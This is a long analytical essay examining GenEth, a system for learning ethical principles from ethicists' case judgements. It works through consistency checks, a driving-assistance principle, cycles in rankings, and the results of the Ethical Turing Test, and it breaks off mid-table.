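The check that caught the comfort-pill judgement tests whether a judgement is plausible. The preferred action must do better than the rejected one on at least one duty, by satisfying it more or violating it less, so a positive case must have at least one duty difference above zero. The check is lenient, since one degree on one duty is enough, however badly the preferred action does on the rest. It also stops an ethicist from preferring one of two actions with identical scores. The differences in such a case would all be zero, and the case would contradict itself because swapping the actions would leave them unchanged.

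GenEth applies this check to the ethicist's judgements but, as far as the 2013 description goes, not to the principle's rankings. Many of those rankings would fail, because every minimum in the last clause is below zero, as in MedEthEx's mixed clause. The clause covers 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 comparisons in which no difference is above zero. One is a tie. In the other 31, the principle ranks an action above another that is at least as good on every duty and better on at least one, which GenEth would reject if an ethicist did it.

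An easy fix is to let the principle return "true" only when at least one difference is above zero. This removes all 32 and loses none of the training cases, since each has already passed the same test. Anderson and Anderson come close to this fix in a one-duty example, where they point out that a minimum of −1 also covers ties, which should be negative cases, and raise it to 1. But swapping never produces a tie, so the principles in the dialogue keep their minimums of −1.

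The other check is for contradictions. A new positive case contradicts an old one if it equals the old case's swap, so finding a contradiction takes at most one comparison per stored case. For example, when the considerable-benefit case first arrived as (0, 2, −2), it matched the swap of the comfort-pill case, which was already on the list.

This shortcut compares duty differences, while the definition of a contradiction requires identical scores. Both tests give the same result in the dialogue, because the two actions always have opposite scores and a difference of 2 can only come from 1 and −1. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) allows scores that are not opposite, so two cases can have the same differences but different scores. If an ethicist judged two such cases in opposite ways, no principle could fit both, but a program that compared only the scores would find no match. Comparing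 the differences is therefore safer, though both tests miss a fortiori conflicts, where the cases are not identical.

The 2014 paper and the 2015 paper on robots guided by principles repeat the earlier description of the contradiction check almost word for word. Neither describes the plausibility check, and both reduce the requests for cases to a help feature that suggests what kind of case might refine the principle. *GenEth* (2018), a version published in the journal *Paladyn*, still bases the principles on a consensus of ethicists.

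### Requests for awkward cases

The 2013 version of GenEth prompts the ethicist for several kinds of case. One is a case in which the ethicist prefers the opposite action to the one preferred in an existing case. The comfort pill was an answer to such a prompt. Another is a case involving a duty, or a combination of duties, that the principle doesn't yet mention. The considerable-benefit case came up this way.

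GenEth also prompts the ethicist for cases that contradict earlier ones. An ordinary counterexample shows that the principle is wrong, and the learner can fix it by changing a minimum or adding a clause. But if the ethicist can think of two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts, no principle based on those scores can produce both verdicts. Either one of the judgements is mistaken or the description of the cases leaves something out.

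Discover Magazine compared GenEth's sequence of prompts to a philosophy professor's dialogue with her students. The comparison is a little generous, because a professor would think up the awkward case herself, while GenEth specifies only the kind of case required and leaves the ethicist to come up with one. The Andersons came up with the silent patient to extend the old principle.

The requests also depend on which duties the principle mentions, which is a poor guide to where its verdicts lack support. All four duties appear in the last clause of the final principle, so a search for missing duties would find nothing, and the case of the dozing resident with the vitamin would never come up. It would be more useful to go through the 12 combinations, remove those that the ethicist has judged or that follow from the judgements, and ask about the rest, which here would take one question.

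### Can a contradiction force anyone to change their mind?

When GenEth finds a contradiction, it lets the ethicist change one of the judgements, add a feature, or widen the scale of an existing feature. The Andersons' 2009 plan did not include changing a judgement. They wrote that if ethicists recommend different actions in two dilemmas with the same profile, there "must" be an undiscovered feature or a need for a wider scale. GenEth is closer to Rawls's method, which allows people to give up a judgement. But in the published dialogue, the ethicist meets two contradictions and one implausible judgement, and keeps every judgement.

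The ethicist could always have removed the contradiction by adding a feature. Suppose somebody enters a hundred cases with verdicts chosen by coin toss, and many of them contradict each other. They then add a feature called "rightness", which scores 1 for the preferred action and −1 for the rejected action in every case, and let *r* be the difference. The rule *r* ≥ 1 covers all hundred positive cases and none of their swaps, so it is complete and consistent even though the verdicts are random. An ethicist therefore never has to withdraw a judgement because of a contradiction, and judgements that pass the check with the help of new features may be no more reliable than they were before.

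A respectable feature can serve the same purpose as one that merely restates the verdict, and it is harder to spot. The comfort pill may be an example. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, deny that notifying the overseer in this case violates the patient's autonomy. In their account, violating someone's autonomy means interfering with their plans. The patient may prefer that the overseer doesn't find out, but this is a preference about what someone else knows, and notifying leaves the patient's own plans intact. Hooker and Kim also assume that notifying does more good. If they are right, there is no reason to stay silent, and the ethicist should have withdrawn the judgement.

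The plausibility check had in effect raised this question. Benefit was the only feature recorded, and it did not support the ethicist's verdict. The program then prompted for a new feature, and the 2013 paper does not list changing the verdict among the ways to resolve an implausible judgement. I think Hooker and Kim's definition of autonomy is too narrow, since being reported to staff for declining a comfort pill is a real loss of control over one's own life. But an ethicist should have to consider the objection before adding autonomy to the list.

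Widening a scale raises a similar suspicion, that the score was chosen to fit the verdict. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* criticizes the Andersons' reliance on Ross but defends putting numbers on moral values. It compares the task to a doctor's request to rate pain from 1 to 10, which annoys patients, though they can usually answer, if only with a range. The comparison works best when the patient doesn't know what will follow from each answer. In the dialogue, the benefit score rose from 1 to 2 only after the ethicist knew that a score of 1 produced a contradiction. But the descriptions had already distinguished a little extra comfort from the end of debilitating symptoms, so the change recorded an existing difference.

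Hooker and Kim take the suspicion further with the example of a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, they argue, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the gain, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. GenEth's clauses never add duties together, so this arithmetic does not apply to it. Once somebody enters the manager's case with a wide enough autonomy scale, the learner can add a minimum for autonomy to the benefit clause, and no number of shareholders will then satisfy that clause. But whoever decides how far to widen the scale will already know what answer the principle is supposed to give.

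### Scoring the new feature everywhere

The best reply to the charge of ad hoc repair is that the ethicist has to score a new feature in every other case, where it can create new conflicts. Suppose the silent patient's reminder came at night and the comfort-pill patient's came in the morning. An ethicist could remove the contradiction between the two cases by adding "night-time" as a feature that favours notifying. But suppose the records also contain a patient who clearly declined the same comfort pill at night, and whom the ethicist said to leave alone. Once the ethicist scores "night-time" there too, that patient's case contradicts the silent patient's. The feature "interaction" avoids this conflict because the patient who declined at night did answer.

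The strength of the reply depends on how many cases have the same scores. A feature that is unrelated to the verdicts, and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, would separate two contradictory cases half the time. If ten cases had the same scores but mixed verdicts, the feature would have to match all ten verdicts. Since it could count for or against notifying, the chance of a match is 2 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. An ethicist might still find a matching feature by luck after trying hundreds. In the published dialogue, each contradiction involved only two cases.

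The reply also assumes that the ethicist revisits earlier cases when a new feature is added. After autonomy was added, GenEth sent the ethicist back to the only earlier case. After interaction was added, the 2013 paper mentions new scores only for the two contradicting cases. The final principle has four clauses for four judgements, and the clause that concerns only interaction rests on a single case.

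The ethicist could have resolved that case without adding a new feature. Silence can be a sign that a patient is ill, so the ethicist could have scored notifying as preventing harm. The case would then have been (2, 2, −2), which the previous principle already covered. Or the ethicist could have reasoned that a patient who says nothing has expressed no wish that notifying would override, and scored autonomy 0 for both actions. That gives (0, 2, 0), which a slightly different set of clauses can fit. GenEth lets users edit their cases, but correcting a score within the existing scale is not among the three repairs it offers.

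Anderson and Anderson claim that when ethicists disagree, GenEth shows precisely whether they differ over the features, their degrees or their relative weights. This looks optimistic given the case of the silent patient, where one contradiction has at least three explanations and the consistency check cannot show which is correct. Another case could help narrow them down. Suppose a resident is sitting up in bed, visibly well, and deliberately ignores the robot's offer of the comfort pill while she reads her newspaper. The robot should notify the nurse if interaction is a duty in its own right, but should leave her alone if silence matters only as a sign of illness, or only because it expresses no wish.

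## GenEth's driving principle and what a perfect fit leaves open

In 2014, Anderson and Anderson applied GenEth to the dilemma of whether a car's automated control should take over from a driver who is speeding, straying out of lane or about to hit something. They published the scores for six cases, the steps the learner took on the first four, and a principle that fits all six. Readers can use these to check the fit by hand and work out how much it guarantees.

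### Six judgements about a car

The dilemma involves five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to people. A collision here means damage to vehicles, so running somebody over falls under the duty to prevent harm. The duty differences in the positive cases follow that order.

| Case | Situation | Judgement | Positive case |
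|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave the driver in charge | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | leave the driver in charge | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | A driver alone in the car starts to brake for a bale of hay, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it stops suddenly | take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
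| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | The car is about to hit a person and the driver has not begun to brake | take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

In Case 1, both actions score 1 on collision and −1 on lane, so they differ only on autonomy. In Case 4, the car suffers some damage either way, but less if the system takes over (−1 rather than −2). The harm scores are harder to defend. Failing to act violates the duty to prevent harm by two degrees when the driver is at risk from the hay bale, but by only one degree when a pedestrian is about to be run over.

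### Raising minimums and adding clauses

The learner raises minimums and opens new clauses as in the earlier examples, but it starts again from a single clause each time the ethicist enters a case. After finishing a clause, the learner sets aside the positive cases that clause covers, so the next clause only has to cover at least one of the remaining positive cases.

| After | Principle |
|---|---|
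| Case 1 | autonomy ≥ −1 |
| Case 2 | lane ≥ 1, or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) |
| Case 3 | no change |
| Case 4 | lane ≥ 1, or collision ≥ 1, or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3) |

Under the rule learned from Case 1, the car would never take control against the driver's wishes. Case 2 contradicts this rule in two ways, because the rule misses the positive case and covers its swap, which would leave the weaving driver alone. The learner sets a minimum for the lane duty to exclude the swap and adds a second clause to cover the positive case. Case 3 introduces two new duties, speed and harm, but the existing principle covers it.

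Case 4 requires wider scales for collision and harm, and its swap forces a minimum for harm. The positive case needs a new clause. Taking control is better by one degree on collision and by four on harm, so the clause could rest on either duty, and the learner used collision. Anyone explaining the judgement would surely say that the car should take control to save the driver, but the clause refers only to damage to the car.

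The article doesn't show the working for the last two cases, but their swaps show what had to change. The last clause in the table covers (0, 0, 2, −4, 0), which would leave the reckless speeder in charge, and (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), which would let the car hit the pedestrian. So that clause needed a minimum for speed and a higher one for harm. The two positive cases needed clauses too. The final principle has five:

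| Clause | Minimums | Training cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lane clause | lane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| Collision clause | collision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| Harm clause | harm ≥ 1 | 3, 4 and 6 |
| Speed clause | speed ≥ 1, harm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| Mixed clause | lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed ≥ −1, harm ≥ −1 | 1 |

(The article's own list of which clause covers which case has the last two clauses the wrong way round.)

Every positive case appears in the table, so the principle is complete. It is also consistent, because no clause covers any of the six swapped cases. None of them is above zero on lane, collision or harm, so the first three clauses don't apply. Only the swap of Case 3, (0, 0, −2, 2, −2), is above zero on speed, and it fails the speed clause's minimum for harm. That minimum stops the car from taking over from the driver on the way to hospital. The mixed clause excludes the swaps of Cases 1 and 3 on autonomy,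 Case 2 on lane, Case 5 on speed, and Cases 4 and 6 on harm.

Anderson and Anderson explain the principle in words by saying that staying in lane is important, that the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and that it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They add that six cases cannot capture everything people would expect of such a system, and that more cases would probably refine the principle.

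### When no principle can fit

Four further results can be calculated from the published cases and clauses, though none of them appear in the Andersons' papers. One is a test for whether any principle can fit a given set of judgements.

Suppose every negative case is the swap of a positive one. Then a principle made of minimum differences can fit the judgements if and only if there are no positive cases *p* and *q*, possibly the same case, whose sum *p* + *q* is zero or less on every duty.

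This follows from the condition that no negative case may be at least as high as a positive case *p* on every duty. Every negative case here is a swap, −*q*, which is at least as high as *p* on every duty exactly when *p* + *q* is zero or less on every duty.

Both of GenEth's checks are special cases of this test. If *p* and *q* are the same case, their sum is zero or less on every duty only when that case has no difference above zero, and the plausibility check rejects exactly those cases. If *p* + *q* is zero on every duty, each case is the other's swap, which is a contradiction. The remaining possibility is an a fortiori conflict, in which *p* and *q* are different cases and their sum is below zero on at least one duty and above zero on none.

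For example, suppose a driver has agreed in advance that the car may step in when she speeds. Taking control then scores 0 on autonomy instead of −1, and leaving her in charge still scores 1. She is now as far over the limit as the driver in Case 5, and the ethicist says to leave her alone. The new positive case is (0, 0, 1, −4, 0). It passes the plausibility check because leaving her alone is better on autonomy. It passes the contradiction check because the swap of Case 5 is (0, 0, 2, −4, 0), which is a different list. But adding Case 5 to it gives

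(0, 0, 1, −4, 0) + (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) = (0, 0, −1, 0, 0)

so no principle can fit both. The ethicist wants the car to override a driver who objects but not one who has consented, with the same speeding in both cases.

The published papers on GenEth describe no check for this. The learner is supposed to continue until it covers every positive case and no negative case. That is impossible here, and the papers don't say what happens instead. The check would be easy to add. Each new case needs one addition for every stored case and one for itself, so checking 100 cases takes 5,050 additions in total. An ethicist who learned of the conflict could then use the three repairs GenEth already offers for contradictions.

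The published checks can miss a fortiori conflicts in answers to the six driving cases. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to answer these cases. The plausibility check rejects the 32 that have the car take control in Case 1, since taking over there reduces autonomy and gains nothing. The contradiction check rejects none of the other 32, but 14 of them contain an a fortiori conflict. Some have the car take over from the driver going to hospital but not from the reckless speeder. Others have it step in for the pedestrian but not for the driver facing the hay bale, although the hay bale case scores at least as high on every duty.

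### Ranking more than two actions

A robot usually has more than two possible actions. The Andersons have it sort them, using the principle to compare two at a time, and carry out the one that comes first. This assumes that the relation defined by a principle is transitive, meaning that if the principle ranks one action above a second, and the second above a third, it must also rank the first above the third. Anderson and Anderson state this without proof in 2013, and the 2014 paper repeats the claim.

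The driving principle is not transitive. Suppose there is a cyclist just ahead, and the car has three options with equal scores on collision and speed:

| Option | Lane | Autonomy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in lane, overriding the driver | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swerve out of lane, overriding the driver | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Leave the driver to slow down | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lane clause ranks braking above swerving, because braking is two degrees better on staying in lane. The harm clause ranks swerving above leaving the driver in charge, because swerving is one degree better on preventing harm. But no clause ranks braking above leaving the driver in charge, which is better on both autonomy and preventing harm and worse on nothing.

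Both verdicts in that chain are two-way. The harm clause also ranks swerving above braking, and the lane clause also ranks leaving the driver in charge above swerving. If two-way verdicts count as ties, as Liao and colleagues propose, braking ties with swerving and swerving ties with leaving the driver in charge, but leaving the driver in charge beats braking outright. Anderson and Anderson (2015) let the system choose any action from the top group of equals. These three actions can't be grouped that way, because braking and leaving the driver in charge would each have to share a group with swerving, even though one beats the other.

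Sorting is then unreliable, because sorting routines save time by not comparing every pair, which is safe only if the relation is transitive. Suppose a routine keeps two neighbouring actions in place whenever the principle ranks the first above the second. If the options are listed in the table's order, the routine makes two comparisons, moves nothing and has the car brake hard. If they are listed in reverse, it again moves nothing and leaves the driver in charge. The car's behaviour therefore depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list the options, and one possible result is an action that is worse than another on two duties and better on none.

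Liao and colleagues define a solution as any action that comes first in some ordering. In their example, they write an ordering as a chain in which the principle ranks each action above the next. All three of the car's options are solutions by that definition. In the same paper, they offer a better method from formal argumentation, which studies how claims attack and defend one another. One action attacks another if the principle ranks it higher. A set of actions is acceptable if its members don't attack each other and the set counterattacks anything that attacks it. Swerving passes this test on its own, and so does leaving the driver in charge. Braking fails because it doesn't counterattack leaving the driver in charge.

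An even simpler remedy for the driving principle is to choose any action that no other action beats outright. There is always at least one, because outright wins cannot form a circle. They are transitive, even though the principle as a whole is not. Suppose *x* beats *y* outright and *y* beats *z* outright. Then the principle covers neither *y* − *x* nor *z* − *y*, and it cannot cover their sum, *z* − *x*. Both differences are at or below zero on lane, collision and harm, so the sum is too. The sum could satisfy the speed clause only if one of the differences did. It could satisfy the mixed clause's minimums for lane, speed and harm only if both differences did, but then both must fail on autonomy, so the sum does too.

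The Andersons' own robot has no such guarantee. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe simulated and physical versions of a robot that works this way. It can charge its battery, remind a patient to take medicine, engage a patient who has not moved for a while, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task. A decision tree checks a series of yes-or-no facts, such as "low battery" and "refused medication", to score each action on seven duties. The robot then sorts the six actions using a ten-clause principle.

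This works in the published examples. In one table of scores from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, reminding is the only action that honours a commitment, and the principle selects it. Liao and colleagues rank the actions for a patient who has refused the medicine, with warning first, followed by notifying, looking for a task, charging, engaging and reminding. All 15 pairwise comparisons are one-way and agree with that order.

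But the ten clauses also allow a circle in which every verdict is one-way. Two of the robot's duties are to stay ready for work, which mostly means keeping its battery charged, and to do good to the patient. Take three invented actions that differ only on these duties:

| Action | Readiness | Good to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 2 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Help | −2 | 1 |

One clause ranks an action higher if it does at least one degree more good, costs no more than three degrees of readiness and is no worse on the other duties. That puts helping above waiting and waiting above charging. Another clause ranks an action higher if it gains at least three degrees of readiness, loses no more than two degrees of good and is no worse on the other duties. That puts charging above helping. The robot therefore has no best action. Any of the three can come first in a sort, and the argumentation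 method accepts none of them. (Liao and colleagues screen out actions that satisfy no duty, as waiting does here, but the circle remains if all three actions also satisfy some other duty equally.)

Each verdict in the circle looks reasonable alone. Losing two degrees of readiness in order to do a little good is acceptable, but two such losses add up to four, which is too many. An ethicist could easily enter all three verdicts as training cases, and they would pass the pairwise test because clauses can fit them perfectly. The circle appears only when the three cases are added together, which gives zero on every duty.

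A system of fixed weights can't rank actions in a cycle, because each action gets a single total. The 2014 paper rejects weights, citing the Andersons' earlier result about medical cases, but weights fit all the driving cases. With weights of 1 for collision, 4 for lane, 3 for autonomy, 2 for speed and 4 for harm, the totals for the six positive cases are 6, 2, 10, 11, 2 and 2, all above zero, so the weights reproduce every judgement. For the three options near the cyclist, the totals are −3 for braking, −3 for swerving and 7 for leaving the driver in charge.

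Judgements must meet a stricter condition to be fitted by weights than by clauses. By a standard theorem on linear inequalities, nonnegative weights can fit the positive cases if and only if no sum of any number of those cases, repeats allowed, is zero or less on every duty. MedEthEx's cases fail this test, because adding the religious refusal to twice the case of the cancer patient gives (−4, −4, 3) + (4, 4, −4) = (0, 0, −1). An ethicist who prefers clauses because they can fit such judgements should also expect them to allow circular judgements.

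### The driver who is slightly over the limit

The driving principle also applies to cases that nobody has judged. One of the Andersons' test questions concerns a driver slightly over the speed limit. They do not publish its scores, but they scored speeding as one degree in the hospital case and two for the reckless speeder. On that scale, taking control from the mild speeder gives (0, 0, −2, 2, 0). The speed clause covers this and no clause covers the reverse, so under the principle the car should take over. Many drivers would find this outrageous and probably switch the system off.

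The six judgements do not require that verdict. If the minimum for speed is changed from 1 to 3 in the speed clause, and from −1 to −3 in the mixed clause, the new principle still covers all six positive cases and none of their swaps, but it leaves the mild speeder in control. Using weights does not settle the verdict either. With a weight of 2 for speed, as above, the total for taking control is −2, but a weight of 4 also fits the six cases and makes the total 2.

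In the medication dialogue, the comfort-pill case settled a similar question by forcing the minimum for benefit up to 3. Nobody entered the corresponding case for speeding, so the learner left the minimum at 1. In the mixed clause, however, the learner set a stricter minimum than the cases required, since −3 would have excluded the same swaps. This makes the principle more specific than necessary, which the Andersons want to avoid.

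The six cases leave most comparisons undecided, like the mild speeder's. On the scales used for these cases, there are 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 possible lists of duty differences. Any fitting principle must return "true" for the 1,645 lists that are at least as high on every duty as some positive case, and "false" for their 1,645 swaps. Each of the other 14,935 lists, 82% of the total, could get either answer. A principle whose clauses use only the positive cases' numbers returns "false" for such a list. Adding a clause with the list's numbers changes the answer to "true" without covering any negative case.

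The published principle returns "true" for 15,610 of the lists. Anderson and Anderson object to decision trees partly because a tree learned from the same cases produces a rule that covers fewer untested examples. But a rule that covers more comparisons does not necessarily decide more of them. In 6,497 of the 9,112 possible comparisons between actions with different scores, the principle ranks each action above the other. This happens, for example, when two actions differ only in that one causes a collision, because the mixed clause has no minimum for collision. The authors' summary, that collisions should be avoided, is therefore more sensible than the principle itself.

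The principle would still be complete and consistent on the training cases without the collision clause, because the only case that clause covers is the hay bale, which the harm clause also covers.

The Andersons acknowledge some of this uncertainty by calling verdicts on untested cases "provisional". They also suggest that a clause might have a degree of certainty, based on how large a majority of ethicists agreed on the cases behind it. But agreement on tested cases doesn't measure the uncertainty about untested ones. Even if every ethicist agreed that the car should stop the reckless speeder, that would not show what it should do about the mild one.

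Their plan to justify a system's actions by citing the cases behind the relevant clause has a similar weakness. If a driver slightly above the limit asked why the car had taken over, the system would cite the case of someone far above it. That is a poor reason, because a more serious case doesn't justify treating a less serious one the same way. A system could avoid giving such reasons by checking whether the new case is at least as high on every duty as one that ethicists have judged. If it is, the verdict follows from their judgement. If not, the verdict depends on where the learner happened to stop raising a minimum, and the system should report this or ask for guidance.

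### Wrong answers that pass

Even a verdict that follows from a judgement is only as good as that judgement. In Anderson and Anderson's medication case, the judgement that the robot should notify the overseer gives (2, −2) on harm and autonomy. If another ethicist made the opposite judgement about the same patient, it would give (−2, 2). Either judgement alone is plausible by GenEth's test, since the preferred action does better on one duty. There is no earlier case for either to contradict, and "harm ≥ −1" fits the first perfectly, as "autonomy ≥ −1" does the second. If the two ethicists used separate copies of GenEth, each would finish with a complete and consistent principle, but the two principles would give opposite instructions.

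Adding more cases helps less than one might hope. Of the 64 ways to answer the six driving cases, 18 pass the plausibility check, the contradiction check and the test for a fortiori conflicts, including the Andersons' own answers. An ethicist could reverse any one of the Andersons' judgements about the weaving driver, the driver going to hospital, the reckless speeder or the pedestrian, keep the other five, and still pass.

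The pedestrian case is the most disturbing of the four. If the ethicist reverses only that judgement, the car takes over to save a driver from a hay bale, but lets an inattentive driver run somebody over out of respect for the driver's autonomy. These judgements contain no contradiction or a fortiori conflict, and the learner can find clauses that fit them all. People know the verdict is appalling because they know what a pedestrian's life is worth, but the case represents that worth only as a difference of two degrees on harm.

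## The test of GenEth's principles against five ethicists

GenEth's checks would accept the verdict that leaves the pedestrian to be hit, but almost any ethicist would object to it. Anderson and Anderson gave ethicists a chance to object in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original 1950 proposal, a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. The Andersons' test instead has an ethicist and the system each choose between two actions in the same dilemma. The system passes if "a significant number" of its choices match the ethicist's, though the Andersons don't specify how many that is.

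The test's 28 questions covered medication reminders, refused treatment (MedEthEx's dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) agreed with the system's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on every question. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions.

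### Old questions and new ones

Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases. GenEth's principles fit their training cases perfectly, so on these questions the system could only repeat the judgements it had learned from. The outside ethicists provided a useful check on those judgements, but only the other 11 questions tested whether the principles give good answers to new cases. The paper reports no separate score for these 11, and its totals are consistent with the ethicists having agreed with GenEth on anywhere from 38 of 55 answers (69%) to all 55.

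Some of the new questions were closer to the training cases than others. Two concerned driving. In one, a driver alone in the car starts to brake for a bale of hay, this time with no mention of a vehicle close behind. The car will presumably stop in time whoever is in control, so the two actions differ only on autonomy. If so, the question has the same duty differences as the training case in which the driver moves into a clear lane.

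The other case involved the driver slightly over the speed limit. If this case was scored like the other speeding cases, the system would take control. Most of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question, so at least three of the five would have approved. Either those ethicists are stricter about speeding than most drivers, or the system received different scores.

### What the 88% measures

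Random guessing would match about 70 of the 140 answers, so 123 is roughly three quarters of the way from chance to a perfect score. Even the ethicist with seven disagreements matched the system on 21 of 28 questions. Random guessing would do that well only about once in 160 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. But random guessing is a weak baseline, since a car that always took control would match four of the six driving judgements without using any principle.

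On every question, the system gave the answer that most of the five ethicists gave, so no other set of 28 answers could have scored higher. The 12% of the ethicists' answers that didn't match the system's came from ethicists who disagreed with the majority. Anderson and Anderson say that the test can show improvement as the number of matches rises, but no improvement was possible with these ethicists and these questions. They expect a better result if they reword the questions to emphasize the relevant features more. That would probably raise the score, but it would also tell the ethicists which features to consider, and part of what they should be judging is whether the system uses the right ones.

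The Andersons also take the majorities on all 28 questions as evidence of a consensus, but some of those majorities were narrow. The 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, with at most two on each, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one.

| Vote for and against the system's answer | Questions | Same vote without the project's ethicist |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17 | 4–0 |
| 4–1 | 5 | 3–1 |
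| 3–2 | 6 | 2–2 |

On six questions, more than a fifth of the test, the system had majority support only because the project's ethicist agreed with it. Excluding that ethicist lowers agreement to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The system still agreed with the outside ethicists more often than they agreed with each other, since two of them gave the same answer on only 77% of the questions on average.

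No independent group appears to have repeated the test or evaluated GenEth's principles in another way. The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, dates GenEth to 2012–14 and lists several later projects but no new test of it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A learned rule can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. In the hay bale case, the test counts a match even though the ethicist would take over to save the driver and the rule's clause refers only to damage to the car. The driving principle also favors each action over the other in most possible comparisons, yet most of the ethicists agreed with it on all eight driving questions.

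The Andersons have a good reply, which is that people can read GenEth's clauses and so don't need to infer its reasons from its answers. But this makes the test less important, since anyone who works through the clauses can find faults that the 28 questions didn't reveal.

The clauses also show only how the system treats the numbers it receives. An ethicist in the test read a sentence such as "The driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit", while the principle needed a list of duty scores, so somebody had to turn one into the other. A robot in a patient's home would have to do this itself and could easily get it wrong. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that tests of this kind examine how well a system converses, not whether it performs morally significant actions. GenEth's test involves no conversation, but much of the objection still applies,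 because choosing "notify" on a questionnaire is much easier than noticing that a silent patient is ill.

*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) argues that a behavioural test is enough to show that an artificial intelligence acts morally. *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025), by the same author, replies to a critic, Proudfoot. Even on that view, 28 choices between two options would be a very small sample of behaviour.

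Asking for reasons as well as verdicts would make the test harder, though perhaps not hard enough. Aharoni (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4, without telling them which were which, and they rated the model's moral reasoning as better. But finding a reason convincing is little evidence that it produced the verdict. GenEth has an advantage here because its clauses produce its verdicts, even when the reasons are poor.

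### Judgements that fit together and are false

Even if all five ethicists had agreed with the system on every question, they could all be mistaken. This is an old worry about reflective equilibrium, and much of the debate about that method concerns which judgements may enter the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a permissive view that admits any opinion, since the process may change it anyway. The mainstream view admits only judgements that pass a filter such as Rawls's.

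The philosophers Kelly and McGrath argued in 2010 that even Rawls's filter is too weak. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) set out Kelly and McGrath's argument and reply to it in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*. In Kelly and McGrath's example, somebody calmly and confidently holds the judgement "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly," with nothing to gain, and then adjusts all their other beliefs to fit it. A scientist who starts with baseless beliefs about fruit flies is in a better position, because applying the best scientific methods correctly would force her to correct or abandon them. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the starting judgements need some credibility of their own, which reflective equilibrium can't supply.

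Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that the mere possibility of such a result does not discredit the method, since a judgement can seem bizarre to us and still be justifiable. They add that Kelly and McGrath's description of the process leaves out too much. A person has to bring all their relevant commitments and theories into agreement, and the process is also partly social. They think the killing judgement is extremely unlikely to survive it.

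This is a fair defence of the full method, but it does little to defend GenEth, because GenEth compares only a few cases of one kind of dilemma. If an ethicist enters the killing judgement, the plausibility check rejects it, because killing is worse than refraining on harm and autonomy and better on no feature. The ethicist can get past the check by adding a feature that restates the verdict, such as "meets the obligation to kill". The two actions in each earlier case score the same on that feature, so the killing judgement conflicts with none of those cases, and the learner can find a complete and consistent principle that includes it.

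As a safeguard, the Andersons use only cases on which ethicists agree. How much this helps depends on whether the ethicists make their mistakes independently. If each of five ethicists is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if all five learned their answers from the same textbook, asking five is no better than asking one. The Andersons don't say in the paper how they chose the four outside ethicists, or whether those ethicists hold different moral theories.

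### Leaving disputed cases alone

Ethicists disagree about more than details. The Andersons answer that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. They expect this to leave plenty for machines to do, since people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat us than on how we ought to treat one another. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) repeat this claim, and the test gives it modest support. The most contested domain was refused treatment, where the agent is a human health worker, and agreement was clearer in the other three. Anderson and Anderson say that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive domain, though they built MedEthEx for it.

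A machine can't easily avoid deciding a disputed case when it has only two options. If ethicists disagree about whether a car should take over from a driver, a car that doesn't decide leaves the driver in charge, which is what one side wanted. The problem is worse for the eldercare robot, which would naturally avoid deciding whether to notify a nurse by asking one, and asking her already notifies her. A rule against deciding disputed cases therefore needs a default action for each dilemma, and somebody has to defend that default to the ethicists who think it is wrong.

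The rule also needs a way to tell when disagreement is genuine. If a 2–2 split among outside ethicists counts as genuine, the rule would exclude six of the 28 questions. The Andersons might reply that better wording would have removed some of those splits, but they report no second round with reworded questions.

### Three consistent judges and a circle

Pooling judgements from several ethicists can create conflicts that no single ethicist's judgements contain. This happens most simply when different ethicists supply different cases. If one says the robot should notify, and another says it should not in a case with the same scores, the pooled set contains a contradiction even though each ethicist is consistent.

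Having every ethicist judge every case and keeping the majority verdicts removes contradictions of this kind. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so if two majority verdicts contradicted each other, at least one ethicist would have given both and been inconsistent already. The same argument rules out a fortiori conflicts. GenEth can therefore always find a complete and consistent principle for the majority verdicts if it can find one for each ethicist alone.

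Three majorities need not have a member in common, however. Suppose a patient refuses medicine, and the robot can leave her alone, remind her again or notify a nurse. Three ethicists agree on these invented scores:

| Action | Autonomy | Preventing harm | Sparing distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind her again | 0 | 1 | −1 |
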